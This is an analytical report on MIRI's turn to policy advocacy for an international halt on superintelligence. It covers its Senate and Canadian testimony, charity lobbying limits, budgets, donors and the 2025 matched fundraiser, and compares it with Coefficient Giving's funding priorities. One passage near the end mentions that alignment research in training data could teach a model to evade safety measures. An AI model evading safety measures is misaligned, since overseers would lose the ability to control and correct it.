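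MIRI's argument against pacing is that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first dangerous one, so a slower race could still produce it. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that safety researchers learn from more capable models, and that a halt would leave them studying old ones. Harms and Collier disagreed about the underlying question of whether lessons from weaker systems still hold for much stronger ones.

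That autumn MIRI published a position statement by Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the institute's behalf. Scher wrote that MIRI had warned of extinction for more than two decades but that people in policy had only recently become aware of the danger.

All three approaches require much of the same equipment. To verify a slowdown, rival governments would also need to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues therefore propose first steps that do not commit anyone to a halt, such as tracking chips, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and developing hardware that can report how a chip is being used. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI said it had only just begun to work at this level of detail and wanted to give politicians proposals they could use immediately.

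## How MIRI reaches policymakers and what charity law allows

MIRI has few people who can take its proposals to politicians. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI said that Bourgon, Soares and the researchers on its governance team had done most of this work so far, and that it wanted to hire people with policy experience. One such person, Brian Abeyta, whom MIRI introduced in its newsletter, had just joined. He had been the Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council.

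They mostly try to reach the US federal government, through private briefings, written advice and public testimony.

### The statement to the Senate

In his *Written statement* (2023) to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, dated 29 November, Bourgon asked for new domestic rules and an international coalition. He wanted a federal office that could license the development of the most advanced AI. Until that office existed, Congress could require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Department of Commerce. Congress could also let the institute stop a project that threatened national security.

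President Biden had recently ordered developers to report the results of their safety tests, but Bourgon pointed out that the order did not clearly require them to run any. If testing is optional, companies have a reason to skip it, because they would have to report any bad results. Bourgon also asked Congress to clarify when AI companies are liable for damage, and suggested more public money for research on testing.

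His requests included a registry of advanced AI chips that records their location, owner, use and cluster size, and a larger budget for the Department of Commerce to catch smugglers who evade export controls. He also wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The coalition would explore keeping all frontier hardware in a small number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

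Bourgon therefore covered both ordinary regulation and something close to a halt in five pages. A senator could support the registry or the liability rules without believing that AI might kill everyone, although Bourgon was open about holding that belief.

### Briefings and technical advice

Little is publicly known about MIRI's private meetings with policymakers. In late 2025 MIRI said it was spending more and more time with them in Washington. By March 2026, according to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed Senator Bernie Sanders on the risks of superintelligence.

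The governance team also regularly responds to government requests for public comment or information. In 2024 and 2025 it took part in the working groups on the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. MIRI wanted the EU's rules to address the risk of misaligned AI. In late 2025, the Scientific Advisory Board of the UN Secretary-General invited Aaron Scher, a main author of MIRI's draft agreement, to speak on an expert panel about how to verify what countries do with AI.

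This work is close to what Thiergart wanted from MIRI when she argued for giving technical evidence to scientific advisers and regulators. An official who needs to know whether an inspector can count chips can use MIRI's answer without taking a view on extinction, and can also use it to write a much weaker rule than MIRI wants.

Other appearances in 2026 were aimed at business leaders, students and television viewers. MIRI publicised a clip of Soares with Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, at a CNBC summit for chief executives. In another clip, Bourgon used a Fox News segment about Anthropic's Mythos model to raise broader concerns about advanced AI. He was also due to debate whether governments should ban superintelligence with Dean Ball, one of the better-known critics of a ban, at Yale's Buckley Institute. Ball was delayed on his way there, so the organisers held a fireside chat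 without him.

### Testimony in Canada

Bourgon, who grew up in Ontario, testified to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons on 26 November 2025 (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). The committee was already studying AI and how to regulate it, and other people's warnings had already alarmed at least one member. Thériault, who had proposed the study, said that a statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others "blew me away".

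He asked for very little legislation. He wanted Canadian politicians to say publicly that leading experts consider the race to superintelligence far too dangerous, and to start a global conversation about stopping it. He also suggested that the House call the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. He said Canadians could keep their chatbots, self-driving cars and drug-discovery tools, because only the race to AI that exceeds humans in every way had to stop.

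One member asked whether preventing the worst case would require a moratorium on development until robust rules were in place. Bourgon answered that if one actor slows down, others can still build a dangerous system, so the best chance is for countries to agree on which frontiers they will not push. He did not ask Canada to impose a moratorium.

The other witness, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain, told the committee that Canadian law on privacy, liability and copyright already applies to AI, and that Parliament should look for gaps in it before writing new rules. He also warned that heavy rules burden small companies most. His advice hardly conflicts with Bourgon's, since Bourgon thinks governments should regulate many uses of today's AI much as they regulate other new technology. But existing privacy and copyright laws were not written to stop a company from training a superintelligence.

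The hearing shows a difficulty with taking MIRI's message to smaller countries. Canada cannot halt the race alone, so a member who accepted everything Bourgon said could give speeches and call witnesses but would have no obvious bill to write.

### What counts as lobbying

In everyday speech, most of this work is lobbying. US tax law uses a narrower definition for charities that choose to measure their lobbying by what they spend on it. According to Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021), a fact sheet for nonprofits, there are two kinds:

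- **Direct lobbying** is communication with a legislator that expresses a view about specific legislation.
- **Grassroots lobbying** is an appeal to the public that takes a side on specific legislation and asks people to act, for example by writing to their senator.

Every part of the definition has to apply. The regulations also exempt education and technical advice. A charity may publish a study that supports or opposes a bill if the study sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion and does not directly urge them to act. It may also give its opinion of a bill when a committee or other government body asks for it in writing.

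A MIRI researcher who explains to a senator's aide how a government could track AI chips is not lobbying. She is lobbying if she asks the aide to get the senator to vote for a particular chip-tracking bill, and MIRI must then count the cost of her time against its lobbying allowance. If a Senate committee writes to MIRI for advice on the same bill, she can give its members her opinion of it without using any of that allowance.

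MIRI's newsletter has asked readers to urge their representatives to support an international halt. This call to action probably isn't grassroots lobbying as long as there is no bill or treaty to vote on. If Congress took up a bill to join a halt, the same request would count as lobbying, so the legal limit would matter most when MIRI's campaign was closest to success.

MIRI's status as a 501(c)(3) limits how much of its budget can go to lobbying, including the time of salaried staff. It can spend as much as it likes on other policy work, such as studying verification or explaining the danger to officials in general terms. In *I'm excited to see MIRI focus more on public communications*, a discussion of MIRI's plans, an employee described the limit too broadly, as applying to policy work.

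### The two tests

By default, a 501(c)(3) charity is subject to the "insubstantial part" test, under which lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities. No statute or regulation defines "substantial". The law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett cites two court decisions as limited guidance. In 1955 a court found that lobbying was not substantial when it made up less than 5 per cent of a charity's activities, and in 1974 another found that it was substantial when it took between 16.6 and 20.5 per cent of a charity's time.

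Congress created the spending test to remove this uncertainty. A charity chooses it by filing a one-page form, and then has a limit in dollars. The tax authority's own table, in IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, confirms the formula. For a charity that spends $8M a year, which was MIRI's middle estimate for 2026, it works out as follows:

| Part of the year's spending | Share that may go to lobbying | Amount |
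|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $6.5M | 5% | $325,000 |
| **Total** | | **$550,000** |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the whole $550,000 may go to direct lobbying, but no more than a quarter of it, or $137,500, may go to grassroots lobbying. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* explains that the formula leaves out some costs, such as investment management and certain fundraising, so MIRI's real limit would be slightly lower.

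Each additional $1M of spending raises the lobbying limit by only $50,000, up to a cap of $1M. With a budget of $8M, MIRI could spend about 7 per cent of it on lobbying, not far above the 5 per cent that a court accepted under the older test. The main advantage of the spending test for MIRI is that it sets a definite limit.

Exceeding the limit is also less dangerous under this test. A charity that does so in one year pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, so if MIRI spent $650,000 against a limit of $550,000, it would owe $25,000. It could lose its tax exemption only for excessive lobbying over a four-year period. *Limitations on Lobbying Activities* (2000), a guide by the law firm Venable, adds that unpaid volunteers' time does not count towards the limit and that charities that choose this test are less likely to be audited.

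### What MIRI reported

MIRI chose the spending test. In MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, it filled in the part of the lobbying schedule meant for charities that have done so. It reported these amounts:

| Year | Direct lobbying | Grassroots lobbying | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $232,701 | $0 | $427,858 |
| 2024 | $56,933 | $0 | $475,435 |

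MIRI used a little over half of its lobbying allowance in 2023 and 12 per cent in 2024. It had reported no lobbying for 2022, according to *Machine Intelligence Research* on Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes data from tax returns. The reported lobbying therefore began in 2023, the year MIRI changed its strategy.

These are small sums for an organisation that puts policy and communication first. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, from the news organisation ProPublica, lists MIRI's total spending and pay. On those figures, lobbying took 3.4 per cent of spending in 2023 and 0.9 per cent in 2024. Both are below 5 per cent, so MIRI would probably have been safe under the vaguer test as well. The 2024 lobbying amount would have covered about eleven weeks of Bourgon's salary and benefits. The full $550,000 would pay for about two people at his level for a year, before travel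 and other costs.

The fall in 2024 is surprising because MIRI was building its governance team that year. A plausible explanation is that the new team mostly wrote research, which does not count as lobbying. MIRI's description of the year's work lists papers on testing AI models and on verifying international agreements. The schedule requires only totals, so it is unclear which meetings or documents MIRI counted, or whether it counted Bourgon's requests to the Senate.

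The lobbying limit did not restrict MIRI in 2023 or 2024, and the small scale of its lobbying reflected its own choices about how to use its staff. Those years came before the book launch and the larger effort in Washington that followed. The 2025 figures will be a better guide to whether the limit has begun to restrict MIRI. MIRI signed its 2024 return in November 2025, so on the same timetable the 2025 figures would appear in November 2026.

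### Groups that lobby and mobilise

Other organisations do much more of the political work that MIRI mostly leaves alone. ControlAI mainly briefs politicians, and has taken a draft bill to congressional offices. In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It also says it helps tens of thousands of people contact their representatives, and that more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. These are ControlAI's own figures, and a lawmaker who signs a statement has not promised to vote for anything. But they describe a systematic effort, while MIRI gave no count of its meetings in its December 2025 appeal.

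PauseAI, a largely volunteer international movement, organises protests and helps its members campaign where they live, work that MIRI chose to leave to others. MIRI mainly contributes research, such as the draft agreement, and speakers who can explain why they think a halt is necessary. If a politician asks what a halt would involve, a campaigner can share MIRI's draft, so MIRI does not need an organiser in every constituency.

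This arrangement has a drawback for MIRI. Whoever takes a bill through a legislature has to decide what to give up to get votes, and MIRI distrusts that kind of compromise. ControlAI is unlikely to disappoint MIRI much, since the two want nearly the same thing, but groups that would be content with testing rules or slower AI development might settle for far less.

MIRI could lobby more by setting up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. It could lobby without a spending limit, but its donors could not deduct their gifts. MIRI does not seem to have created one. It doesn't appear to be paying other campaign groups either, since MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* records no grants to others that year. MIRI had little need for a second organisation, because most of its lobbying allowance was unused in the latest published return. A serious bill in Congress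 could change that, because MIRI would then want to ask its readers to support the bill, and on an $8M budget it could spend only $137,500 a year on such appeals.

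## What the new work costs and who has paid for it

That lobbying limit is based on an $8M budget, the middle of a wide range in MIRI's projections for 2026. MIRI thought at the time that fast hiring and large projects could push spending above $10M. It spent about $7.1M in 2025 and between $5.4M and $7.7M in each of the six years before that.

In 2023 MIRI mostly moved its existing budget to different work, and the new strategy has so far cost about as much as the old one. According to tax data on ProPublica, MIRI spent an average of $6.5M a year from 2019 to 2022 and $6.7M a year in 2023 and 2024. Annual spending had already risen from $1.8M in 2016 to $7.7M in 2020, during a research push that began in 2017.

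### What the money buys

MIRI divided its projection for 2026 into three parts:

| Part of the budget | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3M | $1.2M | $2.6M |
| Outreach | $2.0M | $1.2M | $3.2M |
| Research | $2.1M | $0.2M | $2.3M |

The figures add up to $8.1M because MIRI rounded each one. Outreach gets about 40 per cent and research 28 per cent, though MIRI calls the split roughly even. Outreach covers the communications team and some of the policy work. The $2.3M for research includes most of MIRI's governance work, and MIRI now does only a little alignment research.

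Staff account for about two thirds of the budget. The governance researchers need little apart from their salaries, while outreach has $1.2M for programmes as well as staff. Operations include the general cost of running the organisation, which probably rose when MIRI moved to a larger office in 2024 to make room for its new teams.

Pay varies widely within MIRI. In 2024 Yudkowsky earned $599,970, about 9 per cent of MIRI's spending that year and more than twice Bourgon's $241,531. He had earned $188,233 in 2022, the last year before the change of strategy. But in 2021, when MIRI was still a research institute, it paid another employee, Edward Kmett, $599,902, almost the same as Yudkowsky's 2024 pay.

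Most of the apparent rise in executive pay in MIRI's tax returns, from $1.3M in 2023 to $3.1M in 2024, probably comes from MIRI listing more of its staff in that category. Other salaries fell from $2.8M to $1.2M over the same period, so the combined total rose only from $4.1M to $4.3M.

### Checking the figures against the tax returns

Outsiders can use the returns to check MIRI's account of its finances up to 2024. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes, which is close to what MIRI means by reserves.

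| Year | Spending | Donations | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.1M | $4.5M | $8.6M |
| 2020 | $7.7M | $7.6M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $6.8M | $25.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $5.3M | $1.6M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $6.9M | $1.2M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $6.5M | $0.6M | $15.2M |

These figures show that spending was highest in 2020 and lowest in 2022, as MIRI told donors. The 2022 total of $5.3M is within $100,000 of MIRI's own figure.

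The numbers for 2024 fit less well. Late that year, MIRI expected to have spent $5.6M by the end of December, but its tax return shows $6.5M, possibly because a return can include costs incurred but not yet paid. MIRI's liabilities rose from about $0.2M to $1.3M during 2024, enough to account for the gap. The difference matters little for the overall picture, but it is a reason to treat MIRI's projections as approximate.

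### The gifts that carried MIRI through the change

From 2022 to 2024, MIRI spent $18.7M and received $3.4M in donations. It could do this because donors had given it $25.8M in 2021, which was 42 per cent of all the donations it reported from 2010 to 2024.

Most of the 2021 money came from two people who had grown rich through cryptocurrency, Vitalik Buterin and an anonymous investor. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced both gifts in May. The investor made the larger gift, 3,001 MKR, a token that lets its holders vote on how to run the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The same investor had given MIRI about $1M in 2017.

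Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave 1,050 units of its currency, ether, worth $4,378,159 at the time. MIRI had not expected the gift. The two gifts made up 77 per cent of the year's donations. Open Philanthropy had already helped to fund MIRI's work with a grant of about $7.7M in 2020.

MIRI was a minor recipient of Buterin's donations. Commenters on *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, an EA Forum discussion of his gift to a charity evaluator, listed other gifts from the same period, including cryptocurrency then valued at about $1B for Covid relief in India and $330M for a nonprofit that works against ageing. Much of the value of those two gifts was in newer cryptocurrencies, whose prices fell sharply when the news spread.

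The anonymous investor let MIRI spend at most $2.5M of the larger gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6M became available in 2025. The gift could have paid for up to 40 per cent of MIRI's spending in 2022–2024, while Buterin's gift, other donations and older savings covered the rest. That $5.6M was equal to almost four fifths of MIRI's spending in 2025, the year the book came out. The investor gave the money in 2021, when MIRI was a mathematical research institute, and may have paid for much of its 2025 publicity campaign.

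In 2021 MIRI described both gifts as contributions to its research programme. The only restriction it mentioned on the larger gift concerned timing, so nothing in the announcement suggests that MIRI broke a condition by spending the money on communication. But the donors could not have chosen to fund the new strategy, because MIRI did not adopt it until 2023.

MIRI began 2023 with $23.8M in net assets, more than four times what it had spent the year before, so it did not need to ask any donor to back the change first. An institute that depended on annual grants would have had to persuade a funder that a call for a worldwide halt was a good use of money, and might have softened the message to do so. But MIRI's reserves also removed an outside check. If the new plan had been a mistake, MIRI could have followed it for about three years before running out of money.

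### The fundraiser MIRI dropped

MIRI planned to hold what would have been its first formal fundraiser since 2019 in 2024, but called it off. Late that year, it instead published an update saying it expected to have $16M in reserves at year-end, enough for just over two years.

Earlier in 2024, MIRI had expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending. It said this had not happened because it had spent less than planned and because the American and foreign shares and bonds that made up most of its reserves had risen in value. According to ProPublica, MIRI received about $894,000 from investment income and selling assets in 2024, compared with $596,000 in donations.

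That was the smallest amount MIRI had received from donors in any year since at least 2010. It is only weak evidence that donors disliked the new strategy, because MIRI had told them it did not urgently need money. A member of its communications team wrote that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal in 2025. The remark was a reply to a reader who found few details of the year's work in the update and asked why anyone should support MIRI instead of another group concerned with AI risk.

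MIRI said it did not know who would pay for the new work. It thought money might be easier to raise than before, because more people had heard of the extinction argument and the case for a halt was simpler than the case for mathematical research. But many earlier donors had supported alignment research and might not care for communication and policy. If too few donors came forward, MIRI would have to "drastically change" its plans. It asked supporters to give or at least express interest, partly to learn how much it might be able to raise.

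### Why MIRI asked for $6M

A year later, MIRI could no longer put off the appeal. It tries to keep two years of spending in reserve, or $16M at $8M a year, so that it can hire people and start long projects without worrying about the next grant. If it raised nothing more, it expected to end 2025 with $10M, which was $6M short of that target. The book also cost more than it earned.

MIRI wanted $4.4M of the $6M to come from donors, and the other $1.6M was the matching grant from SFF. It also set a more ambitious target of $10M, with $8.4M from donors and the same match. Reaching that target would have raised its reserves to $20M, enough for two years at the $10M a year it thought it might spend if it grew quickly.

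MIRI told donors that their response to the appeal would be "especially important" for its plans because it still did not know how many past supporters would pay for communication and governance work. It had not yet decided whether to hire one or two people for the communications team or many more, partly because it did not know how much money it would have.

A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of MIRI's appeal asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations. The commenter wrote that those organisations had to answer hard questions about their plans before funders who care about effectiveness would support them.

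### How the match worked

For its 2025 round, SFF recruited twelve evaluators rather than simply offering to double every gift. They formed a main panel and two smaller ones concerned with fairness and freedom. Each evaluator estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, then adjusted the estimates after discussion with the others. Tallinn, who provided the money, decided how much weight to give each evaluator and could make final changes.

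The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, the third-largest recommendation. Of that, $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, the largest in the round. Tallinn would pay one dollar for each dollar that MIRI received from others by 31 December 2025. The remaining $215,000 was an early grant that SFF had awarded before the evaluators finished. This grant probably also depended on outside donations, since some of SFF's early grants did and MIRI told supporters that the entire $1.6M did.

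MIRI chose both the rate and the deadline. Other organisations had more time, such as METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do and had until the end of September 2026. SFF's process gave applicants credit for the outside money that a match required them to raise, so MIRI probably qualified for a larger sum by accepting the risk of losing some of it.

Suppose a supporter gave $1,000 on 20 December. MIRI seemed likely to fall well short of the matching limit, so she had good reason to think her gift would bring in another $1,000 that MIRI would not otherwise receive. Donors eventually gave about $195,000 more than Tallinn had agreed to match, so MIRI would have received the full match without her. She could not have known that at the time, and if every donor had assumed the match would be filled without them and given nothing, MIRI would have received no matching money.

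MIRI came close to losing a large part of the grant. Donors gave only $514,853 before 25 December. Had donations stopped there, Tallinn would have matched only that sum, and MIRI would have missed about $1.1M. Donors gave another $1,287,584 from 25 December on. By MIRI's final count, it was still about $387,000 short of the full match at the start of 31 December, the last day, when donors gave $582,427.

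In January, MIRI first put donations at just over $1.6M, barely enough for the full match. The total rose to $1,802,437 after it added cheques posted before the deadline, contributions from donors' employers and some other gifts that arrived early in 2026.

The late rush may have been due as much to the time of year as to MIRI. Americans often give in the last days of December so they can deduct the gift from that year's taxes, and the match deadline gave them another reason not to wait.

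### SFF's decision and MIRI's role in the round

Bourgon and Soares were both evaluators in the round that recommended money for MIRI, which looks like a conflict of interest. They sat on the main panel, which recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's money. The Freedom panel recommended the other $1,561,000, or 97 per cent.

The Freedom panel had three members, two of whom allowed SFF to name them. One was Zvi Mowshowitz, who had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book to general readers and, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, had given MIRI $25,010 in earlier years. The public results do not break down a panel's recommendation by member, so it is unclear how much of the money resulted from his judgment. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when only a few dozen people know the field well enough to judge it, but they make SFF's grant weaker evidence of what an outsider would think of MIRI.

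The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also calculated what a simulated evaluator with the average views of all the panels would recommend. The result was nothing for MIRI and $676,000 for FAR.AI, another research nonprofit. SFF says it prefers to fund projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone finds acceptable, and MIRI seems to be a good example of the first kind. The zero may also mean only that the simulated evaluator placed little value on more money after the Freedom panel had recommended so much.

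In the same round, SFF also recommended $593,000 for the research of Sam Eisenstat, a former member of MIRI's Agent Foundations team. Half of it would go through MIRI, which could receive the money on his behalf but would not be free to spend it on communication.

### Who gave in December

About 350 people gave to the fundraiser. MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person, so the real number was probably somewhat higher.

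| Donors | Number | Share of donors' money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | About $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | About $3,500 |

More than half of the donors were new, which suggests that MIRI's campaign had reached people who had not supported its research. But the returning donors gave about twice as much each, so MIRI still relied mainly on earlier supporters. The 155 who returned were only about 3 per cent of the 4,872 contributors MIRI lists over its whole history. Many of the others gave long ago and may have lost touch with MIRI before it changed direction.

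Gifts varied widely around the averages. About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. The donors MIRI called "small" were small only compared with Tallinn or Moskovitz.

Including the match, the fundraiser brought in about $3.4M, or 57 per cent of the target. Donors gave 41 per cent of the $4.4M MIRI had hoped they would give. MIRI suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have reduced donations, since supporters with money in cryptocurrency had given generously when prices were high. That is plausible given what happened in 2021, but we can't tell from one weak year for cryptocurrency how much the fall in prices affected donations.

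MIRI also called the result its strongest fundraiser ever. Much of the record total came from Tallinn, whose match made up 47 per cent of it. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) had reached the limit of a match worth only $300,000. Donations over the whole of 2017 came to $5.8M, more than the 2025 campaign raised. The result was good for an organisation that had not held a fundraiser in six years, but ordinary donors did not give enough to cover three months of spending at the projected $8M a year.

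### Two large gifts in early 2026

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 looking for the money it had failed to raise. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9M to help it reach its target. MIRI was about $2.8M short by its own count at the time, so the gift closed the gap. MIRI did not say whether the donor was the same person who gave the MKR tokens in 2021.

Soon afterward, Moskovitz gave $10M, which MIRI listed as a donation from him personally and not from Coefficient Giving. Together with the fundraiser, the two gifts came to about $16.3M:

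| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9M | 18% |
| Fundraiser donors | $1.8M | 11% |
| SFF | $1.6M | 10% |

Two people therefore gave 79 per cent of the money, much like in 2021, when two people gave 77 per cent of MIRI's donations. Both times, MIRI's reserve grew from modest to large within a few months, and general support from its readers contributed little.

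MIRI would still have reached its target without Moskovitz's money. The fundraiser and the anonymous gift would have brought its reserves to about $16.3M, almost exactly two years of spending at the projected rate. His money mainly helped MIRI grow, by letting it hire with more confidence and sparing it from spending the year on fundraising.

### The largest donors over MIRI's history

MIRI's public list of contributors includes past matching funds and covers only people and organisations that agreed to appear on it. These were the largest named donors at the end of April 2026:

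| Donor | Lifetime total |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9M |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4M |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6M |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6M |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1.1M |

The list is misleading about who has paid for MIRI because it leaves out the anonymous investor of 2021. Including the 2017 gift, that person had given at least $16.6M, slightly more than Open Philanthropy. The investor and Buterin together gave about $22M, so MIRI had by then received more from cryptocurrency fortunes than from the largest EA grantmaker.

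The list, which MIRI updated before it announced the new gifts, does not name Moskovitz either. Together, Open Philanthropy's total and his own $10M come to about $25.9M. By that count, the fortune he shares with Cari Tuna has become MIRI's largest source of money to date, although some of Open Philanthropy's money came from other donors.

Tallinn has given MIRI about $5M, directly and through SFF. He and Buterin have given over many years, so their support is steadier than one large gift would suggest. MIRI still depends on the decisions of very few people. If Moskovitz and Tallinn both stopped giving, the 2025 fundraiser gives little reason to think that MIRI's other named supporters could replace them.

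### How long the money will last

MIRI said that the donations had "roughly tripled" its reserves. If it started with the $10M it had projected for the end of 2025, the donations raised its reserves to about $26.3M, or 2.6 times as much. MIRI may have rounded up, or it may have ended 2025 with less than it projected. Its reserves would have tripled if it had started with $8.2M.

If MIRI spends $8M a year from the start of 2026, its $26.3M in reserves would last until the spring of 2029. At $10M a year, they would run out in the summer of 2028. These estimates leave out new donations and any investment gains or losses. But MIRI wants to keep two years of spending in reserve, and on an $8M budget it would drop below that level in the spring of 2027.

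Spending could easily rise above $8M. The projection included $0.6M to $1M for new staff, but the communications team alone added eight people by March 2026. At an assumed $150,000 each, including benefits, they would cost $1.2M over a full year.

MIRI has also begun to pay for advertising. In November 2026, *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, described a campaign that MIRI had just launched with the creative agency Don't Panic, including a video for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. Bourgon said the campaign would show people "what they're being signed up for" so that they could refuse. The original budget allotted $1.2M to all outreach programmes in 2026, and cinema and outdoor advertising could use up a large part of that.

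Readers also discussed whether the video was good value for money. It warns that superintelligence threatens everything people love, but rcc complained that it does not define superintelligence or explain the threat, so viewers must visit a website to find the argument. Another reader thought the approach was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI might kill everyone. MIRI could learn something by counting how many viewers visit the site, though a visit would not show that they had changed their minds.

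Whether MIRI needs another fundraiser in December 2026 depends largely on how fast it has grown. If it spends $8M in 2026, it will end the year with about $18M, more than two years of reserves at that rate. It was in much the same position when it dropped its 2024 fundraiser. If it spends $10M, it will have about $16M, little more than a year and a half of reserves at that rate, and under its own rule it would need to raise more.

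In early November 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's website included no new fundraiser, but the previous appeal had appeared only at the end of November, so another could still follow. A further grant from Tallinn was also possible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took applications for its next round until April 2026, with $10M to $20M available on the main panel alone, and expected to announce the results in September.

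## How the strategy stands to the priorities of effective altruist funders

Coefficient Giving shares much of MIRI's worry about AI but mostly funds other kinds of work. *Navigating Transformative AI*, which introduces its AI fund, says there is "a strong possibility" that AI will soon outperform people in nearly all cognitive domains, and lists loss of control among the dangers that could threaten civilisation. The fund has made more than 570 grants. It supports technical safety research, governance and policy work, efforts to bring more people into the field, and new projects that would matter most if very powerful AI came soon. The areas it lists do not include public campaigns or efforts to halt AI development.

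### Where the money goes

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that giving for technical AI safety rose from $46M in 2024 to $157M in 2025. The increase was more than fifteen times what MIRI spent that year. Berger explained that better AI models had made safety experiments more productive, so the field was now short of money and people more than promising directions. MIRI had decided in 2023 that the field was moving too slowly. Both judgements could be right, since research can become much more productive and still not finish in time, but they lead to very different spending.

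One large recipient is FAR.AI. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the record of a $28.7M grant over three years from September 2025. This is about $9.6M a year, more than MIRI's whole projected budget for 2026. Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave $36M to Redwood Research, another safety research group, two months later. Coefficient Giving also gave the $160M grant to Resolution, where several of MIRI's former mathematicians now work, so it is paying for a version of the research that MIRI stopped supporting in 2024.

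Governance is closer to MIRI's present work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, offered money for technical governance, international coordination and general support for organisations. MIRI's governance team works on the first two. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient Giving's governance team listed technology to verify international AI treaties, which MIRI's draft agreement depends on, among the gaps it wanted someone to fill.

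| Kind of work | Coefficient Giving | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | A main priority | A small amount |
| Governance research | Funds many approaches | Mostly studies how to enforce a halt |
| Training people | A main priority | Mentors some junior researchers |
| Public communication | Not a listed priority | The largest programme |
| International halt | Not a listed aim | The central demand |

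### Why a halt ranks low

Berger describes Coefficient Giving's approach to AI as diversified. It has no single account of how to make AI go well, so it funds work that looks useful in many possible futures. A halt looks best if superintelligence is close and alignment is far from solved. If either assumption is wrong, a halt would do less good, but its drawbacks would remain. A funder that hedges could therefore think MIRI has a good chance of being right and still prefer to fund safety research.

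Coefficient Giving has also tried to spend each additional dollar where it does the most good, and to move money between causes when one offers better returns. A campaign for a worldwide halt is hard to compare with other causes in this way because nobody can estimate how much another million dollars would raise its chance of success. Berger wrote that the organisation now needs to think less about these trade-offs and more about ambitious projects, which could make unusual work easier to fund.

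*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an older account of Open Philanthropy's approach, describes another reason for caution, which it calls sign uncertainty. A funder may doubt that reaching a project's goal would be good, as well as that the project can reach it. Open Philanthropy often gave lower priority to goals that might not be good to reach.

This reasoning applies to a halt. Suppose grantmakers score a successful halt at +100 if it prevents extinction, and at −100 if it prevents nothing and leaves governments with oppressive new powers. A grantmaker who is 90 per cent sure of the good outcome expects a score of 80, but one who is 60 per cent sure expects 20. The second would value a campaign for a halt a quarter as much as the first, even if both thought the campaign equally likely to succeed.

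The result depends heavily on the score for a mistaken halt. If that score is only −20, the two people expect 88 and 52, which are much closer together. MIRI thinks extinction would be far worse than anything a mistaken halt could do, so doubts about whether a halt would help or harm should matter less to it. Those doubts would be decisive only for a funder who believed a halt could do harm on a similar scale to extinction.

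Watney, Coefficient Giving's new head of public policy, doubts in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that the transition to powerful AI will depend on a master plan such as a landmark law or a treaty with China. He thinks it is surprisingly hard to know which technical limits would be wise to enforce today. For example, he recalls that a few years ago safety researchers generally wanted to include alignment research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view now is that it should be left out, because it can also teach a model how to evade safety measures.

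Watney wants better institutions that can adapt as evidence comes in. His examples include a stronger federal centre for testing AI, at about $84M a year, and a body that investigates AI accidents as a transport safety board investigates crashes. He also wants carefully prepared proposals ready for when a crisis makes large changes possible. MIRI hopes its off switch will be useful at such a moment.

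Watney wants society to keep its options open so that its mistakes are "fixable, not permanent". MIRI thinks a mistake with superintelligence could not be fixed. If so, gradual learning works only up to some unknown point, and institutions must be ready to stop before they reach it. Watney accepts that decisive action may be necessary at times, and in a couple of years he would be ready to endorse measures that seem radical now. He and MIRI therefore disagree partly about how clear the warning will be.

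### Agreement about speaking out

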